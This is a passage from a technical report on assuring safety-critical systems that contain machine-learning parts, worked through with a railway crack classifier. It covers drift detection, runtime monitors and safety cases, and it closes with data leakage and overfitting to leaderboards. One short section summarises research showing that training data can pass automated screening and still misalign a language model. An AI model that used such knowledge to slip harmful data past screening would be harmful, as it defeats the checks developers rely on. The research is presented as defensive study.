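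A common rule for judging these scores is the Drift Detection Method. After i labelled cases, the evaluator calculates the error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard deviation,

sᵢ = √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i].

It stores p_min and s_min, the values of pᵢ and sᵢ when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest. It issues a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm when the sum reaches p_min + 3s_min.

Suppose the lowest point came after 1,000 cracked rails, when the classifier had missed 5%. Then s_min is about 0.0069, so the warning level is 6.4% and the alarm level is 7.1%. If the miss rate then jumps to 12%, the running average rises slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 cases. The warning comes after about 110 more cracked rails and the alarm after about 245, by which time the classifier has missed about 29 of them. A railway that confirms five cracks a month would wait four years for the alarm.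 The delay is longer after a longer good record. If the lowest point came after 10,000 cases, the alarm would take about 660 more.

The method also assumes that the labelled cases are a fair sample. Since crews normally visit only flagged rails, the railway would have to inspect a random selection of unflagged ones too, few of which would be cracked. The method suits a spam filter, which receives thousands of corrections a day, much better than a detector of rare and dangerous faults.

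Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 academic and industry publications in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and found that performance was mainly monitored by comparing predictions with correct labels. They note that academic work often assumes these labels are available. Only eight of the publications listed monitoring with few or no labels among their goals.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

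One alternative uses the model's own confidence. Many classifiers report a probability with each verdict. If the probabilities are calibrated, about one in a hundred of the photographs with a 1% crack probability really shows a crack. The evaluator can then estimate the miss rate by adding up probabilities:

estimated miss rate = (sum of pᵢ over photographs classified as sound) / (sum of pᵢ over all photographs),

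where pᵢ is now the crack probability for photograph i. Suppose the classifier calls 9,900 photographs sound, with an average crack probability of 0.05%, and 100 cracked, with an average of 95%. The evaluator would expect 4.95 missed cracks and 95 detected ones, which is a miss rate of about 5%.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the calibration, and calibration on old data may not hold when conditions change. If the classifier cannot distinguish cracks on wet track from sound rail, it will give them very low probabilities, and the estimated miss rate could fall while the real one rises. Small calibration errors also matter. If the true average among the "sound" photographs were 0.10%, there would be 9.9 missed cracks and the miss rate would be 9.4%. To tell 0.05% from 0.10%, people would have to inspect thousands of rails that the classifier had passed.

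Another method tests whether errors have become more common, without estimating how common they are. The developer trains a second model to flag photographs that the classifier probably got wrong. Suppose it flags 5% of the held-out photographs, and the railway wants to know whether that share has doubled to 10% in service. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. Each flagged photograph multiplies the score by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each unflagged one by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

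If the share is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, which is 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The railway can therefore check the score after every photograph, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test every day would eventually produce a false alarm. If the share has doubled, the alarm comes after about 150 photographs on average.

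This test is for harmful shift, so a new camera that changes the images without making the classifier less accurate should not raise the score. The test assumes that each photograph has at most a 5% chance of being flagged, whatever came before. A long wet tunnel breaks this assumption because one flag makes another more likely, but sampling photographs further apart can reduce the problem. It is harder to ensure that flags still correspond to real errors, because the second model learned to recognise errors from old photographs and may miss a new kind entirely.

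Drift alone can be a poor guide to a model's accuracy. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, monitored three sets of retail sales forecasts. The inputs and predictions both showed statistically significant drift, but forecast quality remained stable. Alarms based on drift would have led data scientists to repair models that were working.

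Large samples may explain part of this. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the measures Eck and colleagues used, is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 1,000 values in each sample, a gap must reach about 6 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With a million in each, 0.2 points is enough, and a difference that small may not affect a forecast.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

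A monitor helps only with the errors that it catches. Suppose the rail monitor rejects photographs that are too dark, blurred or wet, and the railway inspects those stretches again. In tests, the monitor overlooks 20% of bad frames. If it is no worse on the frames in which the classifier misses a crack, the 5% miss rate falls to

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

But the frames that mislead the classifier may be the ones that look normal. If the monitor overlooks 60% of the frames that the classifier gets wrong, the miss rate falls only to

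0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%.

Both figures can be true of the same monitor, because the 20% covers all bad frames, including many the classifier would have handled correctly, while the 60% covers only the frames that matter.

The classifier missed 50 of the 1,000 held-out cracks, and the developer can measure the second figure fairly easily by running the monitor on those 50 photographs. If the monitor overlooks 30 of them, the estimate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. That is imprecise, but it is better evidence than a precise figure for the wrong set of frames. The developer must not have tuned the monitor on those photographs.

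Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one condition defeats two safeguards. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of safety-argument templates at the consultancy Adelard for the UK's defence laboratory. They give the example of two cameras whose detectors each find 85% of vehicles. If the detectors' failures are independent, the chance that both miss a vehicle is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. If both tend to miss the same vehicles, the chance could be as high as 15%. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for evidence of independence or, more realistically, a limit on how strongly the failures depend on each other.

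Using a different kind of sensor is the most convincing defence against a monitor failing together with the model. Rain on a camera lens does not affect GPS, so the case for independence is stronger for the Collins monitors than it would be for a second network trained on the same images. Language models that grade each other's answers can also have correlated errors if they were trained on similar data.

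A monitor that reads the model's internal judgements is more exposed to the model's own errors. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor trained to predict safety violations by agents that learn from rewards. Its inputs are the agent's Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each available action. On three benchmark problems it predicted violations accurately, with few false alarms, about halfway through a run. The method groups together states with similar Q-values, on the grounds that the agent perceives them as the same. If the agent mistakes a dangerous state for a familiar safe one, the monitor may receive the same Q-values for both and be unable to tell them apart at that moment.

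### The cost of false alarms

Making a monitor more sensitive usually produces more false alarms, and these can far outnumber the useful alarms when faults are rare. Suppose the inspection train takes 10,000 photographs a day, ten of which show cracks, and the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of the good photographs, or about 100 a day. The classifier misses one crack every two days on average. A monitor that catches 80% of these misses finds 0.4 extra cracks a day, with 250 false alarms for each one. If it catches only 40%, there are 500 false alarms for each extra crack.

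Crews who inspect hundreds of sound rails for every cracked one may start to check less carefully. Of the 136 publications that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, one listed preventing alert fatigue as a goal and two listed evaluating monitoring methods. Researchers have proposed many ways to produce alarms but have done much less to study whether people can rely on them.

False alarms can be dangerous as well as expensive, because an aircraft that brakes to a stop may block a runway that another aircraft needs. The Collins design therefore aims to minimise unnecessary stops, and it uses a separate confidence monitor to let the aircraft recover after a temporary intervention. The controller in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, cannot return to normal operation once the fallback starts.

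### The monitor in a safety case

Bloomfield and colleagues show how a safety argument can include a monitor. They divide the argument into claims that the learned sensor has the required properties, that guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted range, and that a recovery action brings it back. A further claim must justify why these together make the system safe. This claim needs most of the difficult reasoning, because three parts that are each sound can still share a weakness or act too slowly together.

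They describe three types of guard. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the model is known to perform badly, such as darkness. A health guard checks for signs of trouble in the model itself. For example, it might alter the most influential features of a photograph 100 times and count how often the model's output stays the same. A behaviour guard checks that inputs and outputs stay within set limits.

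A behaviour guard can do little for the rail classifier, because "cracked" and "sound" are both permitted outputs and a wrong answer breaks no limit. The health guard is not enough either, because a model can give a stable answer to an input unlike anything in its training data, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out. They recommend using the different types of guard together. In their main example they keep machine learning out of the guards, because their argument depends on having more confidence in the guards than in the sensor.

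The templates also list "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. The table applies four of them to the railway.

| Reason for doubt | On the railway | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The guard is too slow | The train has moved on before the guard rejects a frame | Simplify the guard; raise an alert when it falls behind |
| The sensor and guard find the same situations difficult | Faint cracks on wet track deceive both | Use different input data, or estimate the dependence |
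| The guard is overzealous | Crews spend their time on sound rails | Analyse false alarms and missed faults for the whole railway |
| The guard is out of date | A new camera changes normal brightness | Reassess the guard whenever the system or its surroundings change |

The last row qualifies the claim that a developer can replace the model freely. A guard that checks an aircraft's position can stay the same when the developer retrains the network, but one that depends on the model's confidence may need a new threshold each time. Retraining after an alarm can therefore weaken the guard that raised it.

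Testing on real equipment matters for monitors too. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report from June 2026, describes a study of a robot arm designed to grasp space debris, in which runtime monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. Tests on the physical arm also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

### Tasks with no safe fallback

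This approach depends on having something safe to switch to, and for some tasks there is no obvious safe option. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a car often can, and even landing a drone is dangerous if it is above a busy road.

One reply is to restrict normal operation so that a fallback always exists. Sinha and colleagues' controller plans two routes at every step, one towards the goal and one to a place where the drone will be safe without its camera. Both begin with the same movement, so the drone can still take the safe route if the camera fails immediately afterwards. In their simulation, the drone slowed down before a road and crossed only when it had found a route to a safe landing area on the far side. Another controller, which looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, came down on the road. The restriction makes the drone fly more slowly, and the drone can't make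 the trip if there is no safe route across.

Engineers can also provide a less capable alternative, as Boeing did with the older control laws. This works well when a conventional method already exists and the learned model only improves on it. Cofer raises the harder question of whether engineers can build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the learned part. GPS and inertial sensors may be enough for steering along a runway. But if a conventional program could reliably recognise a pedestrian or a cracked rail from a photograph, the learned model would be largely unnecessary.

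A person can be the fallback during trials. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a neural controller that brings one aircraft into formation with another. Automatic protection prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a set area, while a safety pilot on board can take control at any time. This is a sensible way to test the controller, but it provides little evidence about the safety of the same aircraft without a pilot.

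Sometimes the fallback is itself a difficult task. The workshop report also describes a drone that inspects mines, where there is no GPS signal. If it loses contact, it has to retrace its path and land on its own, and a collision on the way could cause a fire or an explosion, so the engineers had to do a hazard analysis of the return flight as well. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a more extreme design, in which a learned system takes over from conventional software for manoeuvres that are too difficult for the software. The safety of those manoeuvres then depends on the learned system, so it still needs to be assured even if it is monitored.

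When the monitor rejects a photograph, the railway can treat the track as uninspected and send a crew or slow the trains. This works for a hundred rejected photographs a day. If a week of rain makes the monitor reject photographs of most of the network, the railway will not have enough crews and will have to slow most of its trains or run them at full speed over unchecked track.

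## The view that safety cannot be assembled from the parts

During that week of rain, every part of the railway does its job, but trains may still run at full speed over unchecked rails. Some engineers regard this as a typical modern hazard and conclude that evidence about the parts, however good, can't add up to evidence of safety.

Systems theorists argue that accidents come from interactions between parts, so a system can be unsafe even when every part meets its specification. Machine-learning engineers argue that learned parts are so entangled that changing one can invalidate the tests of the others.

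### Accidents without a broken part

The systems argument comes mainly from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) says traditional safety tools treat an accident as a chain of component failures. Software doesn't wear out or break at random. It usually contributes to an accident by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe.

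Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with ethylbenzene, which unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst. Up to that point, every physical safety device had worked as designed.

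Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the test. The protection system would also have passed a test of its own requirement, which was to keep liquid out of the flare, but the designers had no requirement about the gas.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives a simpler case, the Mars Polar Lander. Its software probably registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and, as specified, shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The craft hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

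Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process model, its picture of what it controls. Feedback keeps that picture up to date. If the picture is wrong, a sensible decision can be dangerous. The Moerdijk operators added heat because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising.

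### A hazard analysis of the rail system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method based on this theory. It looks for component failures and for unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed", as Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook*. An engineer could apply its four steps to the rail system as follows.

The engineer starts with the losses to prevent, such as deaths in a derailment or among track workers, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is a train running at normal speed over a rail that could break.

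In the control structure, the traffic office controls the trains by setting speed limits and closing track, based on alerts and crews' reports. Maintenance planners decide how often the inspection train runs and how many crews are available, based on alert counts and the evaluator's miss rate. The classifier only provides feedback.

The engineer then asks whether each control action could be unsafe if it is omitted, taken in the wrong situation, taken too early or too late, or ended too soon. Finally, the engineer looks for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action. The table gives some scenarios in which every part meets its specification.

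| Unsafe action | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The traffic office does not slow trains over a cracked rail | The monitor rejects the photograph, but the office's screen shows only alerts, so unchecked track looks like sound track |
| The office slows trains too late | The classifier gives its verdict in 50 milliseconds, but the inspection train sends its alerts only when it returns to the depot |
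| The office lifts a speed limit too soon | The reported position is accurate to 30 metres, as specified, but the crew examines only that exact point, finds sound rail and closes the alert |
| Planners send a crew onto a busy line at night | The classifier raises a false alarm, within its permitted rate |

A list of the model, parameter controller, data channels and accuracy evaluator would omit all four scenarios, because each involves a screen, a schedule or a person outside the ML component. The problems are easy to fix once someone has noticed them. For example, the screen could show unchecked track in a different colour.

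The planners can also make the railway less safe without touching any equipment. Suppose a typical crack is visible for six weeks before the rail breaks, and the inspection train passes every two weeks. If the classifier's misses are independent, the chance that it misses the crack on all three passes is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one in 8,000.

After a year with few alerts, the planners save money by running the train every six weeks. It now passes the crack only once, so the chance of missing it rises 400-fold, to one in 20. If the classifier always misses the same faint cracks, the chance was one in 20 from the start. The classifier's measured miss rate is 5% in all these cases.

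The best evidence that STPA finds such problems comes from a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues, which Leveson describes. Before a fertiliser plant opened, an expert team carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which looks for deviations from the intended design, such as a pipe with no flow. The team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to shut a gas supply valve when another unit tripped, an omission that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team with less than half the people and less than half the time analysed the same design without knowing about the fire and found its cause.

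That result is impressive, but the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed something, so the study could not have shown HAZOP doing better on this fire. The study covers one plant, and Leveson, who reports it, developed the rival method. Because HAZOP also examines a plant as a connected process, the comparison favours one kind of system analysis over another and provides little evidence about the value of testing parts.

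### Entangled parts

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drew the second argument from their experience at Google. They call it the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, a retrained model may give different weights to all the others. The same applies to changes in hyperparameters, data selection and almost anything else. A railway that adds photographs of wet track to the training set may get a classifier that behaves differently on dry track, so it has to repeat the dry-track tests too.

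Even repairing a part can cause harm. Suppose the inspection camera has always taken pictures that are too dark, and the classifier learned from those pictures. If the supplier corrects the camera, the camera will pass a test that it used to fail, but the classifier may start to miss cracks.

Sculley and colleagues also warn that improving one model can make a combination of models worse. This could happen if the railway ran two classifiers and sent a crew whenever either found a crack.

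| | Missed by classifier A | Missed by classifier B | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining A | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| After retraining A | 50 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |

Classifier A is now twice as good and B hasn't changed, but the railway misses four times as many cracks because A's remaining errors overlap more with B's.

Other links run through the outside world. Suppose another department's software reads the crack alerts and sends heavy freight over track with few of them. Some of that track has few alerts only because the classifier performs badly there, so heavy trains run over the cracks it misses. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumer" for software that uses a model's output without the model developers' knowledge, and "hidden feedback loop" for an indirect influence of this kind.

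Sculley and colleagues report no experiment that measures how often these problems occur, and the "everything" in "changing anything changes everything" is an exaggeration. Retraining could change any verdict, but engineers can measure how many it does change. A frozen model doesn't change when somebody retrains another one, although the system around it might. Several of the paper's suggested remedies, such as fixing the versions of inputs and restricting who can use a model's output, also strengthen the boundaries between parts. Entanglement is a good reason to repeat tests after every change and to test combinations, but Sculley and colleagues don't treat it as a reason to stop dividing systems into parts.

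### Equal scores, different models

Research on underspecification provides more systematic evidence. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) argues that this is common and explains many failures in deployment.

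One test compared 1,000 genetic risk scores that performed about equally well on held-out people from the original population. The correlation between performance on those people and performance in a new population was only 0.135, so the held-out results were almost no guide to which score would work best in the new population.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a spread of only about 0.11 percentage points. Such models can still perform differently under stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a 2024 review, notes that the choice of random seed alone could dramatically change a model's behaviour on medical images of eyes and skin.

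*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that a hospital relying on one model exposes some patients to predictions that depend on a random seed. Suppose two rail classifiers each miss 50 of the 1,000 held-out cracks. Both miss the same 20, but each also misses 30 that the other detects. Whether the railway detects those 60 cracks depends on which classifier it happened to install.

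Seeds also make it harder to show that a new model is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of medical-image classification papers had more than a 5% chance of claiming a false improvement. In its simulations, showing an improvement takes more evidence when differences between seeds are taken into account. In the earlier example, the classifiers from five training runs missed between 48 and 90 cracks, so a new classifier that misses 45 may owe its better score to a lucky seed.

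These results are evidence against a contract that relies on a single held-out score, but not against testing the model separately, because the stress tests that exposed the differences also tested the model alone. The railway could train several classifiers, compare them on wet, blurred and dark photographs, and send a crew wherever they disagree.

### Component scores and driving

Driving research tests the sceptics' claim more directly. In offline (open-loop) testing, a model receives recorded images and engineers compare its outputs with what a human driver did. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, so each output affects the next image.

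Codevilla and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared two models with similar offline errors. One crashed in every trial, and the other completed most of them. The model that always crashed had made a large, brief steering error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), the full study covered 45 models, and even the best offline measures only loosely predicted driving performance.

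A simple calculation shows how equal scores can hide such a difference. Suppose two models estimate a car's heading, and each is wrong by half a degree on every frame. One always errs to the left, while the other alternates between left and right. Both have an average absolute error of 0.5 degrees. At 20 metres per second, the first car drifts sideways by

20 × sin(0.5°) ≈ 0.17 metres per second,

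so it is a metre off course in about six seconds if nothing corrects it. The second car stays close to its line.

The problem persists with newer models. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found an even weaker correlation in simulation than earlier studies had. A new score based on the model's uncertainty improved the correlation by more than 13%.

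*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared offline scores with closed-loop vehicle tests under disturbances to the camera and to lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. None of the five disturbances that most increased the camera model's mean squared error were among the five that caused the most driving failures, so an engineer who used that error to decide what to fix first would have chosen the wrong disturbances. For lidar, two of the five matched on the closest comparison.

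However, a better component score can predict system performance much more closely. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on two benchmarks. The usual measure, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, had a correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving quality. As expected, larger distances went with worse driving, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). A composite offline score that included collisions, staying on the road and progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90.

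With only eight methods, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, and the composite score still ranked some methods in the wrong order. Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. The collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because most methods already scored near its maximum. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a claim that component scores can never predict system behaviour, although the people who designed the useful score did so by considering what the whole car had to do.

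It's unclear how far this applies to the rail classifier. The classifier doesn't steer the train, so a wrong verdict doesn't change the next photograph. Its errors affect the railway over weeks, through crews, schedules and speed limits, and no driving benchmark measures these effects.

### Training data that passes its own checks

Two recent findings concern the data channels. Both involve misaligned models, meaning models that behave in harmful ways their developers did not intend.

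Researchers at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) that training data can pass an automated screen and still misalign a small research model. They describe this as a deliberately one-sided test of one defence among several, and nobody deployed the resulting models. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported that data with little effect on its own can become harmful when combined with other data that is clean, so the danger of a set of examples can depend on the rest of the training set. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier.

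These findings support the sceptics on one point, that a developer can't certify each batch of data separately and assume the combined set is safe, just as Shell could not rely on an old test of the catalyst. But the researchers produced the problem deliberately, so their results don't show how often it happens by accident. A railway's photographs of its own track are also less exposed to tampering than data from many unknown sources.

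Testing the trained model may still reveal harm from training data that screening missed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that screens could not tell which of two data sets would misalign a model more, but standard tests of the finished models could detect the resulting broad misalignment. Misbehaviour that appears only under particular conditions would be much harder to catch. Where the tests work, evidence about the model makes up for weak evidence about the data.

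### Guarantees built from parts

Engineers who favour a component approach can reply that some analyses connect a learned part to the safety of the whole system. For example, Sinha and colleagues' guarantee for the taxiing aircraft covered complete trips, assuming accurate speed sensors, reliable brakes and representative calibration data.

Zheng and colleagues point to a related method, conformal perception bounds, which use past errors to limit future ones. In a simple version, engineers record the largest position error on each of n trips and sort the results from smallest to largest. They choose an acceptable risk δ and take as their bound the error at position

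k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 trips and a risk of 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the largest error on the next trip will be no more than 0.8 metres with a probability of at least 95%, provided that trip is drawn from the same conditions. Control engineers can separately prove that the steering keeps the aircraft on the runway whenever the error is below one metre. Together, the two results show that the aircraft will stay on the runway for the whole trip with a probability of at least 95%.

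The engineers have to use the largest error on each trip, because a 5% risk on every frame could add up to 100% after 20 frames. They also have to record the trips with the same steering software, since steering affects what the camera sees next. The proof works, but its perception bound may no longer hold if they change the steering, so perception and steering are still entangled.

The guarantee also depends on the assumption that future trips resemble past ones. The National Academies conclude that the validity of learned parts, especially those that detect new or out-of-domain inputs, depends on assumptions that engineers cannot check before deployment. They also find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events. Whole-system testing has the same problem, because a thousand test journeys of a complete train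 in dry weather reveal little about how it will run in snow.

### Using the parts to organise a system analysis

A more modest reply is that the parts can organise a system-level analysis without replacing it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes how one project did this for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. The engineers broke the mission down into a structured safety argument that addressed matters such as faults and battery power separately. They verified the neural networks that interpret the sonar images, but only some aspects of the complete control loop, in which the vehicle's movements affect what the sonar detects. They used simulation to check their models of the vehicle and its surroundings. The work shows that component and system evidence can fit into one argument.

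Dividing a system into parts also helps to locate the fault after something goes wrong. In a survey for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 30% of participants wanted more comprehensive testing criteria, particularly for whole systems. One said that system tests easily produce outcomes, "but it is hard to find what part went wrong". Another warned that a system can achieve a low collision rate by braking hard so often that other vehicles run into it from behind. A system-level score can therefore mislead in the same way as a component score.

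STPA itself needs a list of parts, although its list includes people and organisations, and the analysis concentrates on the connections. It can supply requirements that a component specification would otherwise lack, because it helps engineers foresee more interactions. Contracts are good at enforcing interactions once somebody has foreseen them. In the rail example, the analysis would add a requirement that the outflow data controller report every rejected photograph as unchecked track. An engineer could write this into the controller's contract and test it.

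Leveson would still object to doing this at the end of a project. She argues that assurance done that late tends to become a search for evidence that the system is safe, and cites the British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, which reached a similar conclusion. A table showing a satisfactory test result for each of the four parts could easily encourage the same habit.

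### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test part of this disagreement by building 60 versions of one system, such as a driving system in a realistic simulator, with different models, monitors, data channels and operating procedures. Some versions would contain faulty parts, and others would have unsafe connections between parts that all meet their contracts.

One team would receive only the component tests and contracts. A second would spend the same budget testing the complete system, and a third would combine component evidence with STPA. Each team would state an upper limit on every version's failure rate, intended to hold 95% of the time. The researchers would then run all 60 versions for long enough to measure the true rates.

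If the component team's method worked as intended, about three of its 60 limits would be too low. If 12 were too low, mostly in versions whose parts all met their contracts, the sceptics would have strong evidence for their view. A limit of 100% would always hold, so the researchers would also have to compare how tight the limits were. If the component team's limits held and were as tight as the other teams', the claim that safety can't be assembled from parts would be wrong for this kind of system.

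The researchers could make the comparison more efficient by choosing conditions in which similar models disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest stress test that can distinguish between two models that fit the same data. The driving studies don't settle the question because they compare individual scores with driving results instead of testing a full set of contracts.

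The organisers can plant only the interactions they have thought of, so this design does not cover cases like Moerdijk, where everyone believed the dangerous reaction was impossible. To cover such cases, researchers could give the teams design documents written for real systems before their accidents, as in the fertiliser study, and mix in documents for similar systems that have run for years without an accident.

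## Can the accuracy evaluator be independent?

All four views depend on scoring a model. A contract includes a miss rate, learning assurance ends with a test of the frozen model, engineers use measured errors to set a monitor's alarm, and tests of a whole system also need a score. If the score overstates the model's accuracy, the safety argument based on it will be too optimistic.

Engineers often ask for an "independent" evaluator, which can mean four things. It can mean that the test data are independent of the training data and of the developers' decisions, that the evaluator's design is independent of the learning software, that the people who run it are independent of the developer, or that the model under test cannot influence the result. An evaluator can meet some of these conditions and not others. For example, a regulator's laboratory could score the rail classifier with its own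 staff and software, but on photographs that the developer had used for training.

### Photographs that are not really new

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model before the test. The obvious case is a test image that is also in the training set. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) lists less obvious cases. Developers often enlarge a dataset with altered copies of its images. If they split the data afterwards, a photograph may end up in the training set and its mirror image in the test set. Leakage can also occur if developers ignore links between samples when they split the data, such as several recordings of one speaker.

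On a railway, the linked samples would be photographs of the same crack. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 held-out images show cracks that also appear in the training set, photographed on other days. If the classifier missed 3 of those, its other 47 misses were among the 700 images of unfamiliar cracks, a rate of 6.7%. Most cracks in service will be unfamiliar, so the reported miss rate of 5% is too low. The developer could avoid this by splitting the data by stretch of track instead of by photograph.

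Sometimes a misleading clue runs through a whole dataset. If crews photographed most of the cracked rails with handheld cameras and the inspection train photographed the sound ones, a classifier could score well by recognising the camera, and a test set from the same collection would not reveal the problem. For speech data, Ferrer and colleagues suggest training a model on only the silent parts of the recordings. If it predicts the class better than chance, the recording conditions are correlated with the class. The railway could run the same check by training a model on photographs with the rail covered.

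Such mistakes are common in published research. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews from many fields that found leakage and related errors.

| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 62 | 62 |
| Satellite imaging | 17 | 17 |
| Medicine (a 2021 review) | 24 | 21 |
| Clinical epidemiology | 71 | 48 |
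| Neuropsychiatry | 100 | 53 |
| Software engineering | 58 | 11 |

The table can't give an error rate for science as a whole, because it includes only reviews that found something wrong. But most of these researchers presumably weren't trying to deceive anyone, and reviewers still found errors in many of their papers. A safety assessor should therefore ask how the developer split the data, even with no reason to doubt the developer's honesty.

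### The best of 100 equal candidates

Information can also leak through the choice of model. Suppose the developer trains 100 candidate classifiers, each of which would miss 5% of cracks in the long run, and scores them all on the 1,000 held-out images. Each candidate should miss about 50, but chance will favour some of them. The standard deviation of the count is

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9.

If the candidates' errors are independent, the lowest of 100 such counts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean:

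50 − 2.5 × 6.9 ≈ 33.

The developer would install the winner and report a miss rate of about 3.3%. On new photographs it would miss 5%, like the other 99. The reported rate is too low even though no test image entered the training set.

The bias is smaller if the candidates make similar mistakes. Suppose all of them miss the same 40 difficult images, and each misses about ten others at random. The best candidate would then miss about 43, or 4.3%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this similarity as a reason reused test sets can stay reliable longer than expected.

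The developer can allow for the selection by widening the margin of error. If the developer fixes all k candidates before the test, then with confidence 1 − δ the winner's true miss rate exceeds its measured rate by no more than

√[ln(k/δ) / (2m)],

where m is the number of test images. With 100 candidates, 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 6.2 percentage points, so a measured 3.3% shows only that the true rate is below about 9.5%. The limit calculated earlier for a single candidate that missed 5% was 8.9%. By trying 100 candidates, the developer gets a better-looking score that supports a weaker claim.

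### Learning from the scores

That calculation no longer works if developers use one score to design the next candidate. As an extreme example, suppose someone submits 400 random lists of verdicts for 1,000 rail images and sees only the overall score for each list. Each list will be about 50% accurate, some slightly above and some slightly below. The person reverses every list that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 400. The combined list will appear to be about 69% accurate on those images, even though the person has never looked at them and would do no better than chance on new ones.

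Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard ranks them. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, limited how often teams could submit and rounded the scores. Blum and Hardt showed that the error of a leaderboard like Kaggle's could still grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

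Their alternative, the Ladder, releases less information. It compares each submission with the best score published so far. If the new score is better by more than a set step, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best published miss rate is 5%. Classifiers that miss 4.5% and 7% both get the reply "5%", so the developer can't learn from small differences. A classifier that misses 3.8% gets the reply "4%".

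Suppose developers make k submissions, adapting each one to the earlier replies, and the Ladder scores them on n test examples. Its error then grows at most in proportion to

(log k / n)^(1/3).

With 100 submissions and 1,000 images, this expression is about 17 percentage points, which is useless for the railway. With a million images, it is 1.7 points. The bound covers the worst case, and the Ladder would usually do much better. In the example of 100 equal candidates, it would most often finish at 4%, which is closer to the truth than 3.3% but still too low. With 10,000 images, it would almost always stay at 5%.

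The protection is weaker if developers can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A railway that let five teams from one supplier query the evaluator separately might need five times as many images.

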